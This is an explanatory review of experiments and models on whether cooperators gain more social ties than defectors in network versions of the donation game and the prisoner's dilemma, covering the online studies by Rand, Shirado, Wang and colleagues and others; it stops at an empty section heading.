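# Are cooperators more popular? Evidence from social networks, and the models built on it

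## What it means for cooperators to be popular

In research on social dilemmas, a cooperator gives something up so that other people benefit, and a defector takes such benefits without giving anything up. Defectors avoid that sacrifice, so biologists and social scientists have long asked why cooperation survives. One answer is that people have some say in whom they deal with, and if they prefer cooperators, then cooperating brings social ties that defecting does not. Many experiments and field studies report this preference. In *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks*, Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022) interpret the experimental results as broadly consistent in showing that cooperators tend to be more popular than defectors, and they use this as an assumption in a mathematical model. Popularity in this literature means having more ties, or being chosen more often,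 than other people, and not having prestige.

### The donation game

Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, define cooperation as an act in which the giver loses c and someone else gains b, where b > c > 0. In the donation game, players choose whether to do this with money. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, set c at 50 units and b at 100, the values used here.

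Suppose two strangers meet once. If both cooperate, each pays 50 and receives 100, and so ends up with 50. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 50 and the defector gains 100. If both defect, nobody gains or loses anything. Defecting therefore leaves a player 50 better off whatever the other does: 100 instead of 50 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −50 against a defector. Since the two will never meet again, someone who cares only about their own payoff defects. Two such people get nothing, although they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

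On a network, each person plays with all their neighbours, and in many experiments must make the same choice towards all of them. A person with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, earns 100m − 50k by cooperating and 100m by defecting. Cooperating therefore lowers that person's earnings by 50 for every tie, and a cooperator avoids a loss only when at least half of the neighbours cooperate too.

Retaliation is also less effective because each player makes a single choice for all neighbours. Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World* that a player who defects to punish one neighbour also hurts the neighbours who cooperate. A player can penalise the defector alone only by cutting the tie.

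Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2011), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, instead let 150 volunteers in Seoul treat each partner differently. In an average round, 73% of them still treated every partner the same way, so "cooperator" and "defector" are fair descriptions of most players.

The payoffs give everyone a selfish reason to prefer cooperators as neighbours, whether or not they like or admire them. From a tie to a cooperator, another cooperator gains 50 and a defector gains 100. From a tie to a defector, a cooperator loses 50 and another defector gains nothing.

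### Ties, consent and assortment

A tie is a link between two people who interact, play together or name each other, and a person's degree is the number of ties they have. Some ties have a direction, so one child may name another as a friend without being named in return. In-degree counts only the ties that others direct at a person. The distinction matters in studies of giving. In *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (Wardil and Hauert, 2016), students chose individual recipients and gave up one token per recipient, who then received two. Every gift was an outgoing tie, so a generous student had many ties by definition, and only the incoming ones could show whether anybody favoured that student.

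Experiments also differ in whether both people must agree to a tie. Shirado and colleagues let one person create or cut a tie alone. Under this unilateral rule, a defector can attach himself to cooperators who would have refused him, so his degree reflects how many ties he wants as well as how willing others are to connect with him. Gallo and colleagues let either person cut a tie but required both to agree to form one, as did Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*. Sohn and colleagues went further and required both people to propose a tie for each round in which it existed. Their defectors made more proposals than their cooperators but ended up with fewer ties. A unilateral rule could have hidden that gap, because all those proposals would have become ties.

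Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to have more ties with each other than chance would produce. If 18 of 20 people cooperate, 153 of the 190 possible pairs consist of two cooperators, so even a random network will look as if cooperators stick together. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of such ties expected after shuffling the players' identities at random. Sohn and colleagues kept each round's network fixed and randomly reassigned the choices to cooperate or defect a thousand times.

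### Four claims under one word

"Cooperators are popular" can mean that their existing ties last longer, that they receive more offers of new ties, that they end up with more ties (a higher degree), or that they earn more as a result. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so. Within a few lines, Bara and colleagues cite different studies to say that players rarely cut ties with cooperators, that cooperators have a higher degree, and that cooperators are "leaders" with high payoffs.

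Sohn and colleagues measured all four in the same sessions. About 96% of ties between two cooperators survived to the next round, compared with 21% of ties between a cooperator and a defector and 14% of ties between two defectors. More cooperative players also had more of their proposals accepted, which gave them more ties, and this relationship strengthened over the 20 rounds. Defectors earned more in the early rounds, and cooperators earned more only later. So all four claims can be true together, but each can also be true without the next.

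A player who starts cooperating late can keep every existing tie and still find few people looking for a partner. Some of the players in Seoul defected early and later tried to cooperate. They often failed to join the dense cluster of cooperators because many people in it were already committed to one another.

Offers don't guarantee a higher degree either, since a cooperator may decline them. Cooperators in Seoul stopped searching once they had enough cooperative partners. The size of the network also limits degree. In Wang and colleagues' 24-player games, nearly everyone had a tie to nearly everyone else by round four when players could change three or five ties every round. With nearly everyone close to the maximum of 23 ties, even a strong preference for cooperators would make almost no difference to degree.

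Finally, a higher degree does not guarantee higher earnings, because ties can be costly to maintain. In Seoul, mutual cooperation earned a player 75 points per partner, but keeping k ties cost 4.4(k − 1)² points in the lower-cost of the two settings. By that formula, a player would net 340 points a round with six cooperative partners, 394 with ten, and only 263 with fifteen. Even when ties cost nothing, their value depends on who the partners are.

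### Eight people, two networks

Assortment can be complete, and cooperators can earn more than defectors, without cooperators being more popular. If four cooperators and four defectors play the donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, and each player has ties only to the other three players of the same type, everyone has degree three. Each cooperator earns 150 and each defector earns nothing.

Now we rearrange the ties. We cut two ties among the cooperators so that the four form a ring, each with two cooperating neighbours, and four ties among the defectors so that they form two separate pairs. Then we add eight ties between cooperators and defectors, so that each cooperator has two defecting neighbours and each defector has two cooperating ones.

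| | Separate groups | Rearranged network |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between two cooperators (expected by chance) | 6 (2.6) | 4 (3) |
| Ties between a cooperator and a defector (expected by chance) | 0 (6.9) | 8 (8) |
| Ties between two defectors (expected by chance) | 6 (2.6) | 2 (3) |
| Degree of each cooperator | 3 | 4 |
| Degree of each defector | 3 | 3 |
| Earnings of each cooperator | 150 | 0 |
| Earnings of each defector | 0 | 200 |

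The cooperators are now more popular than the defectors, but their net earnings have fallen to zero. Each pays 200 to serve four neighbours and gets 200 back from the two who cooperate. Each defector also receives 200 but pays nothing. Hardly any assortment remains, since the number of ties between cooperators and defectors is exactly what chance would give.

So in this game cooperators can prosper without being popular and be popular without prospering. What protects them is the share of cooperators among their neighbours, and a count of ties leaves that out. Something similar happens in a simulation described in *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* reports that cooperators come to outnumber defectors and yet earn less on average, in a network where the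 remaining defectors deal only with cooperators. (The very highest earners in the simulation are cooperators all the same.)

### A preference and a rule

People's preference for cooperators is a matter of degree. In the cheaper setting in Seoul, a cooperator whose partner had just cooperated proposed to that partner again with a probability of at least 0.96 in every round. After a partner defected, the probability ranged from zero to 0.79 across rounds, and it was above one half in seven of the nineteen rounds. Sohn and colleagues write in their main text that cooperators cut off defectors unforgivingly. But their supplementary figures show a milder response, and in the supplement they describe the cooperators as closer to a forgiving version of that strategy.

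A modeller who needs a rule for how ties change from one step to the next (a tie-update rule) can replace such figures with one and zero. Bara and colleagues do this in what they call extreme popularity, where the person choosing always links to a cooperator and always drops a defector. This kind of simplification is normal and makes the mathematics tractable, but it treats a tendency as if it had no exceptions. Whether that does any harm depends on how large the measured preference is, whether it disappears in some settings, and how much a model's predictions change once defectors keep some of their ties.

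### Which comes first

Suppose a survey finds that generous people have more friends. People may be choosing friends for their generosity, but the same correlation would appear if popular people became generous, perhaps because they have more relationships to lose. Takács and colleagues distinguish selection, in which people choose partners for their traits, from influence, in which people come to behave as their partners do. They conclude that there is no simple causal direction between networks, reputation and cooperation.

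Experiments readily show that neighbours influence whether a player cooperates. Shirado and colleagues estimated that a cooperator had an even chance of switching to defection when about 42% of the neighbours cooperated, and a greater chance when fewer did. A defector had an even chance of switching to cooperation only when 86% of the neighbours cooperated. Cooperators with mostly cooperative neighbours thus tended to keep cooperating, while those among defectors tended to stop. A researcher who looked only at the final network would find that cooperators had many cooperative neighbours and might attribute this entirely to partner choice.

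People can also cooperate because they already want more ties. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, attributes much of the benefit of changeable networks to defectors who try cooperating to attract new partners, even while their neighbours defect. Cooperating may well win them those partners. But cooperators are then partly the people who most wanted partners to begin with, and they might have gained more ties anyway.

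That is one form of a wider problem, in which a third trait produces both the cooperation and the ties. An outgoing, agreeable person may seek out more people and also treat them better. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) simulates agents whose behaviour is driven by extraversion, openness and agreeableness. They form ties when they have fewer than they want and, when they have too many, drop the worst defectors first. In a real community, an observer would struggle to tell how far a person's number of ties reflects their temperament and how far it reflects other people's judgement of their conduct.

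Earnings can also affect who is connected to whom. In the growth model of *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment* (2008), newcomers prefer to attach to whoever has the highest payoff, and defectors end up with the most connections while cooperators have a middling number. By contrast, about 60% of the ties that Wardil and Hauert's students added were to people who were doing worse than they were, and most of the ties they removed were to people who were doing better.

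In the same classroom experiment, the number of people a student gave to and the number who gave to that student rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of about 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even with a record of every move over 60 rounds, Wardil and Hauert could not determine which change triggered the other.

Experimenters can remove part of the ambiguity by randomly assigning the opportunities to choose ties. Shirado and colleagues drew pairs at random, told one member of each pair what the other had done in the previous round, and let that person decide on the tie. Outgoing players therefore got no extra chances, and strangers had little except conduct to judge each other by. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, used the same kind of random pairing and found a preference for cooperators. Such designs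 give good evidence on whether people keep and offer ties because of cooperation. They give weaker evidence on how many ties cooperators have and how much they earn, because both also depend on whom the cooperators themselves accept, pursue and drop.

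## Online experiments in which chance decides whose ties can change

Rand and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), nearly 800 volunteers took part. They played in groups of about 20, under one of four conditions. In one, the experimenters reshuffled the network at random every round, and in another the network never changed. In the remaining two, players could change some of their ties, slowly in one and quickly in the other.

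### One round of the game

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reanalyses the data and describes the procedure in detail. Each group began with a random 20% of all possible ties. In a group of 20, that is 38 of 190 ties, or just under four neighbours each. Before each choice, players saw how many neighbours they had and, from the second round on, what each neighbour had done in the previous round. They then played the donation game with the payoffs given earlier, making one choice for all neighbours. Afterwards they learned their own payoff and every neighbour's decision, but not the neighbours' payoffs.

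After players had chosen whether to cooperate, the experimenters drew pairs of players at random, 10% of all pairs in the slow condition and 30% in the quick one, whether or not the two already had a tie. One member of each pair, also picked at random, learned whether the other had cooperated in that round. That person could then cut the tie if there was one, or create it if there wasn't, without the other's consent. Finally, players learned how many people had formed ties with them and how many had cut ties. The game continued after each round with a probability of 0.8, which gives an average length of five rounds.

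Shirado and colleagues, who later used the same procedure, give two reasons for not requiring consent. Most of the models they wanted to test assume that one person can make a tie alone. Asking both people also slows the game down, and online players who have to wait tend to leave.

Each round, a player has a 15% chance of deciding on any particular tie in the quick condition and a 5% chance in the slow one, half the rate at which pairs come up. A cooperator who wants to drop a defecting neighbour therefore waits nearly seven rounds on average in the quick condition and 20 in the slow one, both longer than the average game. But each player in the quick condition makes almost three decisions per round across all the other players, so the group can still reshape its network considerably.

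### What happened to ties and to cooperation

Cooperation fell over time in the reshuffled, fixed and slowly changing networks, but stayed high in the quickly changing ones. Based on the decision counts in Jordan and colleagues' analysis, players cooperated about 48% of the time in the fixed networks, 55% in the slow ones and 62% in the quick ones. These averages include the early rounds, before cooperation had fallen much, so the gap was probably wider in later rounds.

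Rand and colleagues found that players preferentially cut ties with defectors and formed ties with cooperators. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that people were "more likely" to connect with cooperative players and "much more likely" to break with uncooperative ones, which suggests that the reaction against defectors was stronger. The article adds that a selfish player can end up with no ties at all, but the rules make this unlikely to last. An isolated defector needs only one turn as the chooser to form a tie, and in the quick condition he would get almost three turns a round.

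Losing ties also seems to have changed how people behaved. According to Rand, uncooperative players were twice as likely to become cooperative after others shunned them. Chance played a large part in deciding which defectors could lose ties, so this is better evidence of an effect than the same correlation in a survey. The comparison is still imperfect, because defectors with many neighbours had more ties to lose and may have differed in other ways too.

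### When players can only break ties

*Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) described an experiment that gave players less control over new ties and more control over how they treated existing partners. Ten groups of ten people played on a fixed network, and another ten groups played on a changing one. The game lasted 30 rounds, but the players did not know this. Each player chose separately whether to cooperate with each partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player €0.25, and mutual defection earned nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned €0.40, while the cooperator lost €0.10. On the changing network, players could end a relationship after each round, and new partners were assigned at random.

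With separate choices, players had less need to cut ties as a punishment than in Rand and colleagues' game. They still cut ties, mostly with defectors, while pairs of cooperators formed long relationships. Cooperation was significantly higher on the changing networks than on the fixed ones.

The cooperators also ended up in clusters, meaning that a player's partners were often partners of each other. Fehl and colleagues find this remarkable because the players could neither see the shape of the network nor choose their new partners. A plausible explanation is that ties between cooperators lasted while other ties kept breaking. Each break gave somebody a new random partner, and cooperators stopped replacing partners once they had ones who cooperated. If that is right, cooperators can end up together without anyone seeking them out, as long as people leave defectors.

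The two experiments measure somewhat different preferences. Fehl and colleagues' players could react to how a partner had treated them, and that partner may have treated other people differently. In Rand and colleagues' game, a player who was offered a tie with a stranger knew only how the stranger had treated others. Choosing cooperators on that basis is a response to reputation, which is the kind of response that would make a cooperator popular in a whole group. Fehl and colleagues' evidence is also more about how long ties last than how many a person has, because players who gave up a partner were randomly assigned a new one.

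### Why defection kept spreading

If cooperating attracts partners, it can make sense to cooperate even among defectors. Jordan and colleagues expected players in quickly changing networks to cooperate in this situation, and therefore to pay less attention to what their current neighbours did. They tested this by relating each player's next move to the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, analysing players who had defected separately from those who had cooperated.

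Over the whole game, neighbours' choices affected both cooperators and defectors in every condition. With the conditions combined, going from no cooperating neighbours to all cooperating neighbours multiplied a defector's odds of starting to cooperate by about 3.5 and divided a cooperator's odds of starting to defect by about 15. Cooperators were thus much more sensitive to their neighbours' choices than defectors were.

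In the quick condition, by contrast, the neighbours' behaviour had no statistically significant effect before round five on whether a defector started cooperating, but it had a strong effect from then on. The network also settled down around round five, with players forming about as many ties as they cut. Jordan and colleagues infer that defectors at first cooperated to attract new partners, whatever their neighbours were doing, and began to imitate their neighbours once new ties became rare. They also found that the more new neighbours a player had just gained, the less the neighbours' behaviour predicted a switch to cooperation, which supports this explanation. The number of ties a player had just lost made no such difference.

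They state in their abstract that cooperative behaviour is not contagious in more dynamic networks, which is too strong. Over all rounds, the estimated effect was larger in the quick condition than in the fixed one (1.48 against 0.81, on the log-odds scale of their regressions). Even the quick condition's estimate for the early rounds (1.02, too imprecise to distinguish from zero) was above the one for the fixed networks. The better evidence is the increase over time, which was significantly greater in the quick condition than in the other two, but only with p = 0.04.

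Defection, however, spread from neighbour to neighbour in every condition and throughout the game. Jordan and colleagues had not expected this, because a cooperator in a changing network would seem to do better by continuing to cooperate, attracting new partners, and cutting ties to defectors when the chance arose. They suggest that people strongly want to retaliate when others treat them unfairly, even when it leaves them worse off. Players can retaliate immediately by defecting, but they have to wait for a chance to cut a tie.

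They did not measure motives, however. A cooperator who has mostly defecting neighbours, and expects to wait several rounds for a chance to cut those ties, may instead defect simply to stop losing points. Under either explanation, slow tie changes turn some cooperators into defectors, so faster changes should help.

### Nine rates of tie change

Shirado and colleagues tested how far that holds. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 networks with an average of 17 players, and kept the payoffs and the starting density of ties from the earlier experiment. The share of pairs that came up for a decision each round was 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 or 100%, with ten networks at each rate. Players did not know the rate or that the game would last 15 rounds. In the first round, an average of 65% of players cooperated.

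Cooperation stayed roughly level at the 70% rate and declined visibly at 0, 30 and 100%. Shirado and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks" effect. They put more weight on the hump shape than on the exact position of the peak, which is sensible with only ten networks per rate.

The decline at 30% seems to conflict with Rand and colleagues' quick condition, where cooperation remained stable at the same rate. The length of the games may explain part of the difference. If each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, only about one game in 23 reaches a fifteenth round, and a slow decline is hard to see in a five-round game. The earlier result therefore shows that 30% was enough to maintain cooperation for a while, but it doesn't establish a threshold above which cooperation will last.

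In every network whose ties could change, the share of possible ties that existed rose from 20% to between 60 and 70%, then levelled off. This took until round nine at the 10% rate, but happened in the first round at 90 and 100%. While ties were scarce, players often accepted people who had just defected. Once they had more ties, they connected to cooperators at the same rate as before, but accepted fewer defectors and cut off more of them. When chances to change ties are rare, players spend much of the game in the early stage, accepting more or less anyone.

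Shirado and colleagues presume that cooperators also hoped to convert the defectors they accepted. Their estimates of how players responded to neighbours suggest that this was a reasonable risk. If a player has just defected and 65% of their neighbours cooperate, the estimated chance that the player cooperates is 37% in the next round, 52% in the one after and 57% in the third. A cooperator tied to such a player loses points at first, then starts to gain them, and is ahead overall by the fourth round. But these are averages. Some players defected in every round and seemed unaffected by losing ties, and cooperators could not tell them from players who were defecting only temporarily.

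When ties could change most often, the network filled up at once, so cooperators acquired many defecting neighbours before they had seen much of anybody's behaviour. They cut these ties quickly when they could, but defectors used nearly all their opportunities to form ties with cooperators, including those who had just dropped them. In Shirado and colleagues' account, the cooperators could not cut ties fast enough, and some of them gave up and defected in return.

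Cooperators detached from defectors faster than defectors reattached only at rates from 70% to 90%. At the 70% rate, defectors likely to switch to cooperation also outnumbered cooperators likely to switch to defection, but at 30% and 100% they did not.

This account is incomplete, because a random draw decides which member of a pair gets to choose, whatever the rate. Faster change therefore gives cooperators just as many extra chances to cut ties as it gives defectors to restore them. But the rate does affect how long a cut lasts. If defectors always reattach when they get the chance, a cut tie stays cut for about seven rounds at the 30% rate, three at 70% and two at 100%. Losing a tie for two rounds is a small penalty, which may be why exclusion lost its effect at the top rate. Shirado and colleagues did not test this separately. They say their results would probably have been different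 if both people had to agree to a tie, and Wang and colleagues, who required agreement, found that cooperation kept rising with the rate.

### How much sorting it takes, and how much there was

The estimates of how players respond to their neighbours also show why partner choice matters. Suppose 65 of 100 players cooperate and the network has no sorting, so that 65% of everybody's neighbours cooperate. By Shirado and colleagues' figures, about 16 cooperators will defect in the next round and 13 defectors will cooperate, so cooperation shrinks. If ties have instead shifted so that 76% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate but only 50% of a defector's do, about ten players switch in each direction and cooperation holds steady.

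Shirado and colleagues report that by round 15 cooperators had more ties than defectors, and more central positions, at every rate of change. They also list how many offers of each kind players received, about 81,000 in total, and the size of the gap in ties can be estimated from these counts. Because chance picked the pairs, the share of offers that concerned an existing tie shows how often players of each type, cooperators or defectors, were tied.

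| Behaviour in the last round | Tied, while the network was filling up | Tied, after it had levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 38% | 72% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 37% | 59% |
| Both defected | 43% | 65% |

While the network was filling up, cooperators had no more ties than defectors. After the number of ties had levelled off, a cooperator had a tie with about 67% of the other players and a defector with about 62%. In a group of 17, that is 10.7 ties against 9.9, so cooperators were more popular by less than one tie.

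Another way to express this is the cross-tie ratio, the chance that a cooperator and a defector are tied divided by the chance that two cooperators are tied. The ratio would be one if people ignored each other's behaviour and zero if cooperators and defectors were never tied. Here it was about 0.82.

The effect on who was tied to whom was also modest. About 57% of a cooperator's possible neighbours were cooperators, compared with about 62% of the actual ones. For defectors, the figures were 50% and 48%. With sorting this weak, the response estimates imply a slow loss of cooperation, as happened at most of the rates.

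These numbers combine all the rates, and most of the offers came from the fast-changing networks, so the gap may be larger at some rates. They also classify players by a single round. A player who cooperated for ten rounds and then defected once counts as a defector here but still has the ties gained by cooperating. The gap between habitual cooperators and habitual defectors could therefore be wider. This may also explain why pairs of defectors were tied more often than mixed pairs, since in networks where cooperation collapsed, many of those pairs had probably formed their ties while they were still cooperating.

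### What random offers show and what they hide

Players knew almost nothing about a stranger except the last move, so a preference for cooperators among strangers must be a response to that move. The inference is a little weaker for existing neighbours, because players had watched them for several rounds and may have been judging their whole record.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much cooperation matters elsewhere, because players know so little else about each other. The offer of a tie draws the player's attention to whether the other person cooperated and leaves out everything else that people usually choose friends for. Players also answer yes or no about one person at a time. They lose nothing by accepting a cooperator, and doing so does not use up a place that someone else could have had, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they would have chosen that cooperator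 over a defector with other appealing qualities.

Random offers also can't show whom people would look for, because the design presented cooperators and defectors equally often. If players had been free to search, they might have considered only the best cooperators, which would have widened the popularity gap. They might also have approached people they already knew or people close to them in the network, and could then have missed cooperators on the edge of the group.

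The unilateral rule inflates the degree of cooperators as well as that of defectors. When defectors in Shirado and colleagues' experiment pursued cooperators, each successful attempt gave both players a tie. Some of the cooperators' extra ties were therefore to people they would rather have avoided, and they lost 50 points a round through these ties.

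## An experiment in which players choose their own partners

When chance decides which pairs come up, a player can't seek out a good partner. Wang and colleagues let players propose a tie to anyone in their group, and the tie formed only if the other person agreed. Under the payoffs used in 82 of the 94 games, players mostly didn't shut defectors out, even though they could see how everyone else had been behaving.

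### How players found partners

Each group had 24 players and played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. Two cooperators who shared a tie earned 4 points each. A cooperator tied to a defector lost 1 point and the defector earned 7, while two defectors earned 1 point each. Unlike in the donation game, two defectors gained from sharing a tie, and a cooperator lost much less from a defecting partner than they gained from a cooperating one.

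Everybody began with five partners, either in four separate groups of six or in a random network. Depending on the condition, players could change their ties after every round, every third round or every sixth round, and could make up to one, three or five changes each time. A change meant either cutting a tie, which needed nobody's consent, or proposing one. A rejected proposal still counted as a change, so it made sense to ask people who were likely to agree. Accepting somebody else's proposal did not count.

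The limit on partner changes per player over a whole game ranged from one (after round six) to 55 (five after each of the first eleven rounds). Players saw up to five past choices of each of the other 23 players, under anonymous labels. They knew their own partners but did not see who else was partnered with whom.

### 108 people in 94 games

Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the 94 games, which ran over four weeks. They played an average of about 21 games each, but some played once and others many times. Frequent players could distort the results if they differed from the rest or changed their behaviour as they learned the game.

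Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and then fitted a statistical model to each player's average cooperation in each game. The model estimated the effect of the condition while accounting for how many games the player had already played. It also included a term for the individual player, so that one person's repeated games were not treated as data from different people, and a term for the particular game, since the 24 people in a game influence each other.

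This works reasonably well for comparing cooperation between conditions. It helps less with the findings about ties, because the article gives the rates at which players proposed, accepted and cut ties as plain percentages, which a few regulars could heavily influence. We also can't use any statistical model to learn how a larger and more varied set of people would have played.

### Few changes were enough

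When players could change ties after every round or every third round, cooperation started higher than in fixed networks and stayed between 80 and 100% for much of the game. One change every three rounds, or three in a whole game, was enough to raise cooperation by a statistically significant amount. More frequent changes raised it further, but by less and less. When players had only one opportunity to change ties, after round six, the effect was small, and it was statistically significant only for those who started in the random network and could make three or five changes at once.

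Wang and colleagues found no minimum rate that tie changes must exceed to help cooperation, although some researchers had inferred one from Rand and colleagues' results. They attribute the stronger effect in their games to free choice of partners and the need for consent. This is plausible, but their payoffs and pool of players also differed from Rand and colleagues'.

Cooperation then collapsed, and ended as low as in the fixed networks. Mason, Suri and Watts (2014), in *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation*, reanalysed the games (109 games and 114 players, by their count) and concluded that defection began to spread in round six of twelve, earlier than the phrase "endgame effect" suggests.

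Mason and colleagues also followed people from game to game. With experience, players cooperated more in the opening rounds and switched to defection more abruptly, and under these payoffs the switch moved earlier, towards round five. They conclude that players were learning to win ties by cooperating and then to exploit those ties. They warn that the experiment was not designed to study learning, so this is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. But if it is right, regular players knew that cooperating attracts partners, and some cooperated for that reason alone.

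### Cooperators who accepted defectors

By Wang and colleagues' measure of assortment, ties between two cooperators were more common than expected by chance for most of the game, and ties between a cooperator and a defector were less common. Ties between two defectors were about as common as expected by chance. The players' decisions show that this pattern mostly arose in ways other than strict exclusion of defectors, although strict exclusion would produce the same pattern.

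When players could change ties every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals that defectors made to them. They rarely cut ties with defectors, even though they lost points on every such tie. Only 10% of all changes were cuts, and the rest were proposals. Under the extreme popularity rule, a cooperator would reject every proposal from a defector and cut every existing tie to one.

The defectors' choices also kept the two types apart. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a tie to another defector as to a cooperator (0.24 against 0.10). An observer who saw only the resulting network might wrongly attribute all of the separation to cooperators' dislike of defectors.

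It isn't clear why the defectors didn't ask. They may have expected cooperators to refuse, which would have wasted a change. Defectors were much keener in the two experiments where approaching a cooperator carried no such risk. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, nobody could refuse a defector, and defectors pursued cooperators at nearly every opportunity. In Seoul, Sohn and colleagues let each player make up to twenty free proposals a round, and defectors made more than cooperators did.

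But fear of refusal alone should not have stopped defectors from asking cooperators. With a 40% chance of acceptance, asking a cooperator was worth 2.8 points a round on average, while asking a defector who was certain to accept was worth only 1. Asking a defector was the better choice only for someone who thought cooperators would accept less than one time in seven. Defectors may have been that pessimistic, or they may have expected the cooperators to start defecting soon. It is also unclear whether the two rates are adjusted for the number of cooperators a defector could still ask. Most defection happened late, when many defectors already had ties to most of the group.

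### Four points or one

Wang and colleagues argue that players rarely cut ties because a cooperating player could gain more by using the same change to add another cooperator. Adding a cooperator brought such a player 4 points a round, while cutting a defector saved 1. With eight rounds left and everyone's behaviour unchanged, that is 32 points against 8. A cooperating player with only one change to make should therefore look for another cooperator and keep the tie to the defector. Defectors had no reason to cut anyone, because they gained from every tie.

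This explains why players who could make only one change per round rarely used it to cut a link. It can't explain why cooperators accepted defectors' proposals, since they could refuse without using up a change. A cooperator who accepted seemed to be agreeing to lose a point every round.

The most likely reason is that a person who defected last round may cooperate in the next. If the chance of that is p, a cooperator can expect 4p − (1 − p) points from the tie, which is positive whenever p is above 20%. In a game with different payoffs, Shirado and colleagues estimated this chance at 37% for a defector with 65% cooperating neighbours. If Wang and colleagues' defectors were even roughly as likely to switch, cooperators could expect to gain by accepting them and by keeping them. A cooperator planning to defect soon had even more reason to accept, since a defector gains points from every partner.

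The choice between adding and cutting also doesn't explain what happened once there was nobody left to add. A group of 24 has 276 possible ties, of which 60 existed at the start. Players who can each make three proposals per round can add the other 216 in three rounds if they waste none and nobody refuses. The networks did fill up about that quickly, and some became complete. After that, a player who cut a defector didn't give up a chance to add someone else. Yet when a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators responded by defecting themselves, and defection spread through the group.

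Cooperators had a strong short-term reason to defect. In a complete network, a cooperator with 20 cooperating and three defecting partners earns 77 points a round. Cutting ties with all three defectors would raise this to 80, but defecting would raise it to 143. Cooperators had built a dense network by accepting nearly everyone, which made defection extremely profitable for anyone who no longer worried about losing partners. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that the growing number of ties increased the temptation to defect.

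### Making defectors expensive

To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues ran 12 more games with different payoffs. A cooperator now lost 5 points instead of 1 when a partner defected, and two defectors each lost 1 point instead of gaining 1. The other payoffs stayed the same. Three of the games were controls with a fixed network. In the other nine, players could make one, five or 23 changes to their ties after every round. With 23 changes, a player could reconsider every other member of the group, so cutting a tie never meant giving up the chance to propose a new one.

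| | Original payoffs | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per round from adding a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Saving per round from cutting a defector | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of cooperating at which a partner becomes worth having | 20% | 56% |
| Value to a defector of a tie to another defector | 1 | −1 |
| Cuts as a share of all changes | 10% | 22% |

Cooperation rose to nearly 100% and stayed there until about round ten, when, according to Mason and colleagues, it collapsed. In seven of the nine games with changeable ties, it was above 90% in nine of the twelve rounds. The collapse came later as players gained experience, whereas under the original payoffs it came earlier. Even one change of ties per round raised cooperation well above its level in the fixed networks, but 23 changes raised it little more than five did.

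Wang and colleagues had not been sure this would happen. Raising the loss from a defecting partner also gives a nervous player more reason to defect first, so cooperation could have fallen. Game theory offered little guidance on this, because it predicts that purely selfish players will defect in every round under both sets of payoffs. It does predict different networks, with such players adding ties under the original payoffs and cutting all of them under the changed ones.

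The players' actual behaviour lay between these extremes. In the early rounds they added ties much as players had under the original payoffs, and the networks became even denser. Once defection started to spread, they cut ties as quickly as they could, and the assortment measure rose sharply. It had been close to zero before then because nearly everyone cooperated, which left little room to exceed chance. If 23 of 24 players cooperate, 92% of all possible ties are between cooperators, so even a group that isolates its one defector can exceed chance by only eight percentage points.

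Cooperation was high for most of the game, though players rarely excluded each other. The prospect of exclusion may have been enough to deter people from defecting. Fear that cooperation would collapse could also have deterred them, since a player in a complete network of defectors earned 23 points a round under the original payoffs and lost 23 under the new ones.

The rise in cuts from 10% to 22% supports the explanation, but it doesn't show exactly how much more often cooperators dropped defectors. The figure includes cuts that defectors made to other defectors, which the new payoffs also encouraged. Players allowed 23 changes a round, more than any group had in the original games, could also cut freely once they had nobody left to add. According to Mason and colleagues, the two sets of games ran one after the other and shared some players, so part of the difference may come from experience.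 A better test would have kept the number of changes and the pool of players the same and changed only the cooperator's loss.

The experiment in Seoul supports the same conclusion under quite different rules. A defector gave a cooperating partner nothing, and each additional tie cost more than the last. In the setting with lower costs, a sixth partner added about 40 points to a player's costs, so one who cooperated brought a net gain of 35 points and one who defected a net loss of 40. Ties also lapsed unless both people proposed them again, so dropping a defector required no effort and used up nothing. Only about a fifth of ties between cooperators and defectors lasted another round.

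How strictly people avoid defectors thus seems to depend on how much a bad tie harms them compared with what they could gain from the best other use of the same move. People tend to keep a tie to a defector when cutting it would mean passing up a more valuable new partner. They become much stricter when the bad tie does more harm than a new partner would do good, or when it takes a place that a better partner could fill.

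Payoffs are not the only influence, however. *Dissertation abstract* (Ule, 2006) summarises laboratory experiments in which players retaliated against free-riders by excluding them, even though this lowered their own payoffs. Average cooperation ranged from 66 to 93% in the conditions where players could choose partners, against 35% where they could not. In the complete networks, Wang and colleagues' cooperators could have saved a point by excluding a defector, but they usually defected instead. Players in both experiments may have been angry at defectors, with those in the complete networks expressing it by defecting, which also paid better.

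### Whether the cooperators had more ties

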